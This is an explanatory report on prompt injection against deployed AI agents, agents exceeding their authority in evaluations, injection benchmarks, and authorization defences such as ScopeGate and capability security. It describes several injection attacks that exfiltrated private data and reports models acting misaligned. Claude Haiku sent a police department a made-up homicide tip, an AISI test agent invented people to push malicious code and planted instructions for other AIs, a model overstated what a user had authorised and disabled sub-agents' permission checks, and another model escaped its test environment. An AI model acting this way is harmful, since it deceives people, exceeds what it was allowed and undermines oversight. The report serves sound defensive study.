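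Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less serious behaviour, some of it outside tests. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and that it has briefed the White House and notified each agency.

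Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The model had seen nobody. The police website probably had no reason to refuse the message, since a tip form has to accept messages from the public. Anthropic lacked a check to stop a model from submitting a real form that its task did not call for.

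*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This removes the risk in tests, but many agents in ordinary use need the web to do their work.

Other developers have had similar problems. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. It also reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, left its test environment to look up answers.

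### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took actions on the live internet that AISI had not approved and that targeted real people or organisations.

AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

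That percentage is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs an error in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve as intended. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used, which made similar misconduct easier. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

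In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also attempted prompt injection itself by leaving instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them, which could have let it use their access. AISI found no real-world harm as a result, though it says some actions had limited effects.

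AISI had given these agents internet access so that they could download tools. The same connection let them contact strangers, and AISI had not told them not to. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

The activity lasted from 25 July until 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI is now adding finer network controls to these exercises, along with monitoring that can block an action during a test. It will also require a specific reason before giving an agent internet access.

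## What have researchers shown against deployed agents?

The reported attack on Cline is one of the few public cases in which an outsider's text caused a company's agent to act against the company. Most public knowledge of such attacks comes from researchers, who typically build an attack, test it on accounts they control and report it to the vendor. Because the products are real, these demonstrations show what an outsider could have reached through them, but not how often anyone has tried.

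Most of the demonstrations involve stealing data, which requires the agent to have access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, although an agent that can write to a database could still damage it.

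Serious software flaws usually get a severity score out of 10 and a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue. Flaws in agents don't always get a CVE number, partly because vendors sometimes reply that nothing in their software is broken.

### Borrowing one user's rights

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using the emails and files that its user can open. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security reported a flaw in it that they named EchoLeak. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, reports that an outsider with no account at a company could extract that company's data by sending a single email. Copilot read the email while working for the user, followed the instructions in it and put private information into a web address that led to the attacker's server. The user didn't have to click on anything. The attack got past both Microsoft's classifier for detecting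 injected instructions and its filter for removing links.

The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw CVE-2025-32711 has a severity score of 9.3. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, according to Information Security Buzz. Microsoft said that customers didn't need to do anything and that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft runs Copilot itself, so it was well placed to look for earlier attacks.

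Copilot used only the access rights of the person who received the email, so the intersection rule would have allowed every step. Copilot still has that access because it needs to read the person's mail to answer questions about it. A new way of getting instructions in or data out can therefore expose the same information again. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, describes one that Varonis found. A specially made link could get Copilot to carry out a stranger's prompt without the user's consent and send out the user's data. Microsoft patched the vulnerability in August 2026.

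Agents that work with code often act with their user's access rights too. Many developers use GitHub's MCP server to connect an agent to their projects. The server uses the developer's own account, so the agent can also read private projects, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. Invariant Labs relied on this access in its May 2025 demonstration, where both the hostile instructions and the private data were on GitHub.

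In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers set up an account with one public project and several private ones. They posted an issue to the public project, as any stranger could, and included instructions for an agent in it. When they asked an agent to look through the project's open issues, it read the planted one, collected information from the private projects and published it in a pull request (a proposed code change) that anyone could read. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the account holder's plans to move to South America and their salary.

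Claude Desktop, which the researchers used, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. A careful user could have stopped the leak, but Invariant says many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Restricting which tools the agent could use wouldn't have helped, because the user had approved every tool involved, as akhilesharora points out in *Exfil through an approved tool*.

Invariant describes the problem as architectural. The server's code worked as intended, so GitHub couldn't solve the problem alone by patching it. Invariant recommends limiting an agent to the projects it needs, and sells software that enforces such limits. Its example rule allows only one project per session. That rule would have prevented the leak, but it would also prevent an agent from copying a fix from one project to another, which is ordinary work for a developer.

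The GitHub case has no CVE number, and akhilesharora found no official reply from GitHub. Maple wrote in *The Dark Side of "Just Hooking Up" AI Agents to GitHub* that there was no known active attack at the time. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would scan tool calls involving public projects for secrets such as access keys, and block them. This closes a common way for credentials to leak, but it probably wouldn't have caught the salary information in Invariant's test, because a salary isn't a credential. The agent also keeps its access to the private projects.

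A similar flaw turned up a year later in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and managing software projects. The security company Manifold Security published the flaw on 21 July 2026, according to *Invisible Ink* (2026). The attacker needs access to one project, where they submit a pull request whose description contains text that an agent can read but human reviewers can't see.

*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes a test by Manifold in which a developer asked an agent to review an attacker's pull request. The agent copied confidential wiki pages from a second project, which the attacker couldn't open, and posted them on the pull request. Every step used the developer's real permissions, so the activity looked authorised.

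Microsoft already had a partial defence called spotlighting, which marks outside text so that a model can more easily distinguish it from instructions. The tools that returned wiki pages and build information used it, but the one that returned pull request descriptions didn't. Microsoft acknowledged the report. Underhill mentions no attacks outside the researchers' test.

Adding the missing marking would make the attack harder without changing what the agent can reach. According to InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026), Microsoft released a hosted version of the server for general use in August 2026, and Microsoft engineer Farhan Shahnewaz praised it because the assistant inherits exactly the developer's permissions, which Shahnewaz calls the first thing every security team asks about. This stops a developer from using an agent to exceed their own rights, but Manifold's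 attack needed no more than those rights.

### Borrowing a shared or administrative account

An agent with an administrator's account can expose far more from a single message. Supabase provides databases for app developers, who can set row-level security rules that limit which rows of a table each user may see, so that one shopper can't read another's orders. In mid-2025, researchers at the AI security company General Analysis showed how to bypass these rules through Supabase's MCP server.

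*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a scenario in which a developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor reads the customers' messages while connected to the database through service_role, a role exempt from every row-level rule. One message contains instructions, which the agent follows by reading private data elsewhere in the database and writing it into the support ticket, where the customer who sent the message can see it.

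Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) says that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. It also disputes the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security, which it says remains fully enforced, but concedes that the server in this case operated at a higher privilege. Both statements can be true, since the database enforced its rules wherever they applied. The second is the one that matters to a customer, because those rules didn't apply to the agent.

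Checking the developer's identity wouldn't have helped, because the developer who runs an app can usually read its whole database. The agent needed its own, narrower role with access to the support tickets but not the other tables.

Supabase lets customers limit the agent to reading, to a single project or to certain groups of tools. Read-only mode would have stopped General Analysis's attack because the agent could not have written to the ticket. The agent could still have read everyone's data, though, and if the developer had given it a tool for sending email, it could have emailed the data out. Supabase says prompt injection remains its main concern even in read-only mode.

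Supabase also wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands in the data, and experimented with classifiers to find dangerous content. It says these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. Its main advice is never to connect an agent directly to live customer data. But it admits that many people who build software by prompting an AI have no separate test database, and no security team to tell them they need one.

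A Copilot Studio agent can process forms submitted to SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and data. The security company Capsule Security found that an attacker could submit a form containing instructions and get the agent to send company data to a server the attacker controlled. CSO Online (2026) reports that the data at risk from this flaw and a related one at Salesforce included personal information and customer records.

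The person submitting the form may have no account with the company. In MITRE's CVE catalogue, Microsoft describes the flaw, CVE-2026-21520, as one that could let an unauthenticated attacker view sensitive information. The agent therefore couldn't have been relying on the submitter's permissions. It presumably used connections that its maker had set up and that every submission shared. If the agent had been limited to the submitter's permissions while reading the form, an attacker could have stolen almost nothing through it.

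Capsule reported the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026, according to Claw Times. The patch reportedly didn't fully prevent data from leaving, but this claim deserves some caution because it comes from a news site summarising another outlet's article. No attacks on customers through this flaw appear to be publicly known.

Capsule disclosed the related flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce at the same time. Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described", and it now requires a person to confirm actions involving email by default. This adds a check on one way data can leave, but an agent with access to every customer record can still read them all before asking for confirmation.

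Build systems also tend to hold shared credentials because they publish software for a whole team. In April 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan disclosed that attackers could use GitHub comments and pull request titles to make coding agents reveal a build system's access keys. VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* lists affected products from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The agents could post the keys in a GitHub comment, so an attacker didn't need a server to receive them.

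### One agent recruits another

Companies use ServiceNow to handle internal requests, such as reports of broken laptops. Its Now Assist agents can find other agents and hand work to them. In November 2025, AppOmni published findings by Aaron Costello, then its head of security research, that an attacker could use this feature to reach a more powerful agent through a harmless one.

Costello created a user who could submit tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, then submitted a ticket containing instructions as that user. An administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, which only required reading and summarising it. The agent followed the instructions and recruited a second agent, which could create and change records. Together they copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them.

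In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to send confidential records out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

The second agent had more powerful tools, but both agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the task. Three default settings connected them: the language model supported finding other agents, ServiceNow automatically put agents in the same team when a customer deployed them to the same chat interface, and each agent was visible to the rest of its team. Customers often didn't realise their agents formed a team.

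ServiceNow could have stopped the copying by limiting the second agent to the first agent's permissions, which didn't include changing records. It could also have restricted both agents to the permissions of the ticket's author while they processed that person's text. The author was logged in, so ServiceNow's software could check whether they were allowed to read the confidential ticket, and they weren't. When an email comes from a stranger, a system has much less information about what the sender is allowed to do.

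ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello calling the discovery alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". AppOmni describes only its own tests, not attacks on customers. It recommends putting agents with different duties in separate teams and requiring a person to approve powerful actions. That month, AppOmni (2025) announced a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents, so it had a commercial interest in the problem. But ServiceNow's reply confirms that the agents behaved as Costello described.

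### Are criminals using indirect prompt injection?

Criminals had started to experiment with indirect prompt injection by 2026, but there is little public evidence that they were using it widely or with much success.

Google looked for prompt injections in an archive of the public web that adds two to three billion pages a month. Software picked out pages with phrases typical of injections, a Gemini model judged what the text was for, and people reviewed the results. Many of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business or requests for AI systems to stay away. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files, and most of those looked like experiments by individual website owners. Google didn't find significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

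The number of malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the starting number, so the increase could be only a few pages. The archive also leaves out most social media. A scan of public websites can't find instructions in private emails, support tickets or company documents, which are the places that matter for most of the flaws researchers have disclosed.

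Researchers have found a few real campaigns. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* documents injections on live websites. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes one of them, a scam page with hidden text meant to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it.

Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports two more attacks found by the security company Zscaler. In one, a fake documentation page told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by sending cryptocurrency to the attackers. In the other, a site impersonated a cryptocurrency service and tried to get agents to recommend it as the real one. The attackers had pushed both sites up the search rankings so agents were more likely to find them. Some models made the payment when Zscaler tested them, but Mascellino doesn't report any real victims. The first site also tried to trick human developers.

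Proofpoint, another security company, found criminals advertising tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. Calendar invitations can be particularly useful to attackers because some calendars add them before the recipient accepts, and an assistant may then read them while summarising the day. But Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and doubts whether agents would read the text in one of the PDFs as the seller intended.

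When Proofpoint reported its findings in July 2026, it had not established that attackers were widely exploiting these techniques, according to Underhill (2026) in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. Proofpoint suggests that most criminals haven't switched to them because tricking people still works so well.

Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, because when an agent forwards a file with its user's permissions, the file service records a normal request from a legitimate user. Microsoft could search its servers for signs of EchoLeak, but a small company that runs an MCP server on a developer's laptop may keep no useful record of what the agent read before it acted.

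### What did vendors repair?

Vendors mostly made it harder for an attacker's instructions to reach the agent or for data to get out, and left the agent's authority unchanged. Sometimes they had little choice, because a mail assistant has to read mail and a code reviewer often has to look at more than one project. Blocking a route for data to leave is still worthwhile in those cases, because an attacker can't use stolen data without receiving it.

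These leaks are often hard to block because the data leaves through a feature that people want. In four of the six main cases, it left through a pull request or a ticket, which the agent was there to help with. A vendor can block links to unknown servers without losing much, but it can't stop a support agent from writing in support tickets.

Several vendors therefore rely on a person to approve each action. Approval would have stopped some of the attacks if the person had read the request carefully. Supabase recommends manual approval but warns that users will tire of it, and that an attacker may push the important part of a request off the screen.

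Excess authority was easier to avoid in the cases involving shared or administrative accounts. An agent that lists support tickets doesn't need a role exempt from every rule in the database. Of these vendors, only Supabase announced plans to narrow the authority itself. It planned tokens limited to particular tools and data, and a version of its server that uses a customer's existing row-level rules.

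| Case | Authority borrowed | Source of the untrusted text | Route out | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | One employee's access to mail and files | An outsider's email | A web address containing the data | Fixed the flaw on its servers; Copilot still has the user's access |
| GitHub MCP server (2025) | A developer's GitHub account | An issue on a public project | A public pull request | Later blocked credentials in tool calls on public projects; private projects remain in reach |
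| Azure DevOps MCP server (2026) | A developer's permissions across projects | A pull request description | The attacker's pull request | Acknowledged the report; the hosted server still inherits the developer's permissions |
| Supabase MCP server (2025) | A database role exempt from row-level rules | A customer's support message | The customer's support ticket | Offers read-only and narrower modes; advises against using live data; planned limited tokens |
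| Copilot Studio, CVE-2026-21520 (2026) | Probably connections set up by the agent's maker | A submitted form | A server the attacker controls | Released a patch, which reportedly didn't fully stop data from leaving |
| ServiceNow Now Assist (2025) | An administrator's rights, used through a second agent's tools | A low-privileged user's ticket | The same user's ticket | Called the behaviour intended and updated its documentation |

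## How often do models obey injected instructions, and are their calls checked?

An injected instruction causes harm only if the model attempts the action and the surrounding software allows it. A company can make the first less likely by choosing a model that rarely obeys injected instructions, and the second less likely by checking each call before it runs.

### Why a low rate still matters

Suppose a model attempts an unauthorised action in a fraction p of attacks, and the software runs a fraction q of those attempts. Each attack then has a probability pq of causing harm. If n attacks are independent, the chance that at least one causes harm is

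1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ.

Suppose a company's agents make 50,000 calls a month to read outside messages, and one message in 50 contains an attack, for a total of 1,000 attacks. If the model obeys one attack in 1,000 and nothing checks its calls, the company should expect about one harmful action a month, with a 63% chance of at least one in a given month. If a check blocks 99% of the harmful calls, the company should expect one harmful action roughly every eight years.

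Real attacks aren't independent. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the agents reading those inboxes all use the same model, they may all resist the email or many may obey it. Attackers can also keep only the wordings that work.

### Low-cost models and flagships

Mellafe Zuvic reported attempt rates for 27 models in June 2026. An attack counted as successful if the model made an unauthorised tool call or output a unique planted value that showed it had obeyed. The tests ran in a sandbox, so the rates measure attempts, not breaches.

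In Mellafe Zuvic's study, the mean rate of attempting the injected action was 60.3% for 12 low-cost models and 18.9% for 15 flagship models. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted it every time and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, but some flagships also had high rates. The study gives no paired confidence intervals for the two averages. Mellafe Zuvic sorted the models by cost and suitability for heavy traffic, without data on which ones companies use.

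The wording of the attack can matter as much as the model. In separate runs, Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude instruction with one that presented the same action as necessary for the user's task.

| Model | Attempts after a crude instruction | Attempts after one that fits the task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57.1% |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 45.9% |
| Latam-GPT, in English | 32% | 52% |
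| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 24% | 4% |

A company that tested Gemma only with crude instructions would have concluded it was immune. The Spanish result is the opposite, but Latam-GPT ran in a compressed form without its usual way of calling tools, so the cause is unclear. One person wrote all the attacks for this comparison and delivered them all in single-turn conversations, so other people's attacks could give quite different rates.

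The gap between cheap and expensive models matters because companies have a reason to use cheap ones for high-volume work, where an agent may read the most outside text. The gap may be shrinking. In *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, Pogorelec (2026) reported in October that Claude Haiku 5.5 had improved considerably.

### Results from late 2026

The usual test format comes from AgentDojo (2024), which gives an agent an ordinary task and hides hostile instructions in the data it reads. The security company Gray Swan now runs a harder version, built with model developers and government institutes in the UK and US. It tests agents in 37 scenarios with 1,804 attacks from public competitions.

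Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

These figures depend heavily on which attacks the test includes. The Decoder earlier reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, but the same model's rate was 4.8% in the September results. The newer test had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and also counted answers from an older model that sometimes takes over for safety reasons.

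A fixed set of attacks also can't adapt to the model, so Gray Swan trains an automated attacker called Shade, which gets 200 attempts at each scenario. For coding and computer use, Shade trains on the same scenarios used in the tests. The table shows how often attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded.

| Test | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Shade, coding | 9.26% | 2.05% |
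| A stronger version of Shade, coding | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Shade, controlling a computer | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Attacks on a web-browsing agent | 2.64% | 0% |

Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistic because real attackers usually don't know the exact setup and risk being caught if they keep trying. That seems fair, but persistence helped the attacker a lot. With the safeguards on, about one attempt in eight succeeded, yet the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

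Without extra safeguards, all of the stronger attacker's successes came through the older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A filter meant to prevent hacking redirected about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8, which made another kind of attack easier. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. Customers use the whole system, so the 56.87% figure reflects their exposure to this attack better than Fable 5.1's perfect record does.

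The browser result is the most encouraging. None of 1,100 attempts succeeded when Anthropic turned on a mode that scans incoming text for injected instructions and uses a classifier to block dangerous tool calls. This mode reduces both probabilities, p and q. But the attackers had developed those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the new defences.

OpenAI has also had to look for harder tests. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) reported in July that its latest models scored too well on the commonly used tests for the results to be informative, so the company trained a model to attack its other models instead. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, so about 29 in every 1,000 indirect attacks succeeded. This figure isn't comparable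 with Anthropic's because the companies used different tests.

Buyers often can't compare how well different developers' models resist injection. In June 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of agent use, OpenAI for one and Google for none. Independent tests help, though many come from companies that sell security products. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, which covers long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, is the only one known to have successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. When a model resists every attack in other tests, it may only be because nobody has found the right attack yet.

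### What agent frameworks check

Developers often build agents with a framework, a software package that passes the model's tool calls to the tools. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. By default, all of them let developers choose which tools to offer the agent (tool gating), but none checked whether a particular call was allowed to run with the values the model supplied (per-call authorization).

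For example, a company might use tool gating to let a support agent issue refunds but not delete customers. Tool gating doesn't determine whether a particular customer should get a refund, or where the money should go. The frameworks can also check that a value has the right form, such as a number for the amount, but an attacker's account number has the same form as anyone else's.

LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool the model named and run it. Developers can attach code that observes each call, but that code can't reliably block the call. They can also add a step where a person approves it. In LlamaIndex, a person can approve a call only if the tool's developer built in that step. Stripe's toolkit limits which actions an agent can take, and the Stripe account holder can restrict the toolkit's access key. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount and customer the model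 supplies.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with LangChain and a simulated merchant. A scripted model output proposed changing the account that receives the merchant's earnings to an attacker's account, and LangChain made the change. Because the harmful output was scripted, the demonstration shows only what happens after a model has obeyed. In the terms used above, the script set p to 1, and the observed q was also 1.

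### ScopeGate's five checks

Mellafe Zuvic built a program called ScopeGate to fill the gap. It sits between the model and the tools, and checks each call against a policy written by the company running the agent:

1. **Tool.** ScopeGate refuses the call if the policy doesn't list the tool.
2. **Permitted values.** For some arguments, such as the destination account, the policy lists every acceptable value. Any other value leads to a refusal.
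3. **Money limit.** The amount of a payment or refund must be an ordinary number between zero and a set maximum.
4. **Duplicate protection.** Some calls need an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request. The identifier has to come from trusted software.
5. **Default denial.** ScopeGate allows a call only if it has passed every check, and treats any error as a refusal.

When the scripted model tried again to change the merchant's account, the second check blocked the change because the policy listed only the merchant's real account.

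The policy must never come from the model's output, even indirectly. An injected instruction can change the account the model proposes, and if the model could edit the list, the same instruction could get it to add the attacker's account first. Mellafe Zuvic extends this rule to policies written before the agent starts, and requires the policy to stay fixed for the whole conversation.

Keeping the permission check outside the model's control also protects against a model that tries to bypass it to finish a task. During internal use, Anthropic found rare cases of its new model working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started sub-agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and in each one the model was trying to complete the user's task.

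*ToolFence* (2026) uses a language model as the judge instead. The judge compares each call with the user's authenticated request, and can see labels showing whether a value came from the user, a tool or the agent's own model. It could approve a payment to a new supplier the user just named, which ScopeGate's fixed list would refuse. But an attacker may be able to mislead the judge too. The judge also has to accept some values from tools, since users ask agents to look things up, and one of those values could be the account number on a false invoice.

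### How well did ScopeGate work?

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 fixed ways to get an unauthorised call past ScopeGate, such as altered spellings and unusual kinds of number, and none worked. In another test, a language model made 40 attempts and received the reason for each refusal. Of these attempts, 29 were well-formed unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. Another nine were malformed, and the other two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed.

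These results are weak evidence of what a more skilled or patient attacker could do. ScopeGate always gives the same answer to the same call, so an attacker would need to find a hole in its code. An earlier version had a hole that let it accept the special value "not a number" as a payment amount, because that value is not greater than any limit. The fixed tests exposed the mistake, and Mellafe Zuvic corrected it.

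In a simulated payment service, GPT-4o mini, GLM-4.5-Air and Latam-GPT each attempted an unauthorised payment in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked every one. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a test with two of these models. Ten calls are too few to show how often it would block legitimate calls in real use.

A company has to list acceptable values in advance, which is easy for its own bank account but harder for new suppliers or email recipients. Listing them is practically impossible for free text, such as a reply to a customer. If an agent copies private data into a support ticket it is allowed to edit, as in the Supabase demonstration, every value checked against the list can still be correct.

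The checks also treat each call separately. If the policy allows refunds of up to $500 to a listed customer, an agent could send that customer 20 refunds of $400, or $8,000 in all, as long as the trusted software supplied an identifier for each. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on the combined effect of actions as one of the main unresolved gaps in authorization for agents.

### Should frameworks or their users own the checks?

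Mellafe Zuvic does not call the missing checks vulnerabilities, because the frameworks' documented designs leave authorization to integrators, the developers who build products with them. This is reasonable, because LangChain's developers can't know which bank accounts a merchant has verified or how large its refunds usually are. Surapani and colleagues likewise make the organisation that deploys an agent responsible for its tools, credentials and policy. A framework that refused every call until someone wrote a policy would also frustrate developers building harmless agents, and many would probably switch the check off.

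But a framework can build in a check even if its developers don't know the right values. It could require a policy before running any tool that changes something, and let tools that only read public information run as before. An integrator would still have to write the policy, but couldn't forget that one was needed. Stripe could go further by having its toolkit prompt for a spending limit during setup, since Stripe already knows which calls move money. The audit covered only Stripe's public code, so its remote MCP server may already have such checks.

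## How does capability security keep authorities apart?

ScopeGate and similar checks take a supplied name, such as a bank account number, and determine whether to accept it. An operating system built on capabilities doesn't need this step, because a capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. A program therefore can't name a resource that it has no permission to use.

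One way to make capabilities unforgeable is to store them where programs can't access them directly. Lampson and Sturgis (1976) describe this approach in *Reflections on an Operating System Design*, their paper on Cal, a system they helped build at Berkeley between 1968 and 1971. Cal's kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, kept a list of capabilities for each running program. The program referred to a file by its position in the list, such as item 2. If the list had ten items, the program couldn't gain another capability by giving a different number. Each item recorded what the program could do with the file, such as read it or write to it.

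### The compiler with two capabilities

In the confused deputy story, a user destroyed Tymshare's billing file by giving its name to the compiler. Hardy describes how capabilities would have prevented this:

1. The engineers give the compiler a capability for writing to the statistics file, STAT.
2. The user gives the compiler a capability for writing to the file that should receive the debugging output.
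3. The compiler uses the first capability for the statistics and the second for the debugging output.

Neither the user nor the compiler has a capability for the billing file, BILL. The user may know the file's name, but the compiler accepts only capabilities, so the name doesn't help. In the university lecture *Object Capabilities*, Heiser (2026) replays the attack with a modern compiler and gives the reason it fails: "Can't name object if don't have access".

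STAT is safe too, because the user has no capability for it and so can't choose it as the debugging file. A billing clerk with a capability for BILL could still ruin that file by passing it to the compiler, but the clerk could have ruined it without the compiler.

The programmers can still make a mistake, such as using the STAT capability in the code that writes debugging output, but they no longer need rules about which directories or file names to refuse. Hardy's colleagues had feared that capabilities would take up most of a system's storage. Their capability systems were actually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced many mechanisms for naming things and checking permissions. Hardy was not a neutral observer, since he had joined Key Logic, the company behind the KeyKOS capability system.

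### Four models

Miller and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement about capabilities comes from people using the word for different things. They compare four models:

- **Access lists.** Each resource has a list of who may use it.
- **Capabilities as rows.** Each user or program has a list of what it may use. The name comes from a table of permissions with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. An access list is one column of that table.
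- **Capabilities as keys.** A program holds keys that it can copy and give to anyone. To use a resource, it chooses both a lock and a key.
- **Object capabilities.** A capability is a reference to an object, as in many programming languages. A program can use an object, or send it a message, only through such a reference.

| Property | Access lists | Capabilities as rows | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
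|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a resource always brings the authority to use it | No | Possible | No | Yes |
| A program has to select the authority it uses | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Programs can create new subjects with their own permissions | Not in practice | Yes, in practice | Yes | Yes |
| A program can pass authority only to programs it has access to | Unspecified | Unspecified | No | Yes |

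The first two properties prevent the attack on the compiler. If only the second held, the compiler could still try each of its keys on the user's file until one worked. The first rules this out because the name and the permission arrive together.

In the third property, a subject is anything that has its own permissions. Systems with access lists usually give permissions to user accounts rather than to individual programs, because programs start and stop too often for someone to keep the lists up to date. In an object-capability system, each running program is a separate subject, so a user can start a program with access to one file instead of everything the user owns. The fourth property controls how authority spreads.

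Miller and colleagues consider the object model the true one because it describes nearly all the major capability systems ever built. Linux also has a feature called capabilities, which divides the administrator's powers into about 40 parts, such as permission to restart the machine. Heiser points out that these limit which system calls a program may make, not which objects it may use, and that they don't prevent a deputy from being confused.

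### Are capabilities and access lists equivalent?

Miller and colleagues argue that access lists and capabilities differ in how permissions change and how a program refers to a resource. An access list is stored with the file, whereas a capability is stored with the program and leads to the file. A table of permissions doesn't show these differences because it only records who has access to what at one moment. Access lists record that table by column and capabilities record it by row, which is why a common objection treats the choice between them as bookkeeping.

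In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that access control and capabilities differ. They designed a small programming language with two sets of rules. The access control rules check each attempt to write to a memory location. The capability rules stop a program from ever obtaining a write reference to a location it isn't allowed to write to.

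Suppose a program may write to location A but not location B, and it tries to store a reference to B in A. The access control rules allow this because the program writes only to A, but the capability rules stop it because the program isn't allowed to hold the reference to B. The access control rules allow everything the capability rules allow, but this example shows that the reverse is false. Both sets of rules still prevent a program from writing where it has no permission.

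### Attacks that capabilities don't stop

Rajani and colleagues also proved that capabilities can't prevent every confused deputy attack. In their model, capabilities stop the attack on the compiler, in which the attacker chooses the file, but they don't stop an attacker from influencing what a deputy writes to a file the deputy chose.

Suppose a program copies messages from a public inbox into a protected record. It has a proper capability for each and never mixes them up. An attacker who can write only to the inbox still controls what goes into the record. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, an attack on a database through text submitted to a website. The influence can also be indirect, as when a program writes one of two fixed values to a protected file depending on a setting the attacker controls.

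Capabilities would stop all these attacks if the deputy never held a capability for anything the attacker wanted to change but couldn't change directly. But then the deputy could do very little. Rajani and colleagues say their conditions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

One proposed defence, provenance tracking, labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it. The system then refuses to write a value from an untrusted source to a protected location. The complete version stops every confused deputy attack in the small language used to study it, but it adds work while the program runs. Programmers also have to mark exceptions. For instance, a customer's bill should depend on the size of the program the customer compiles, even though the customer controls that size.

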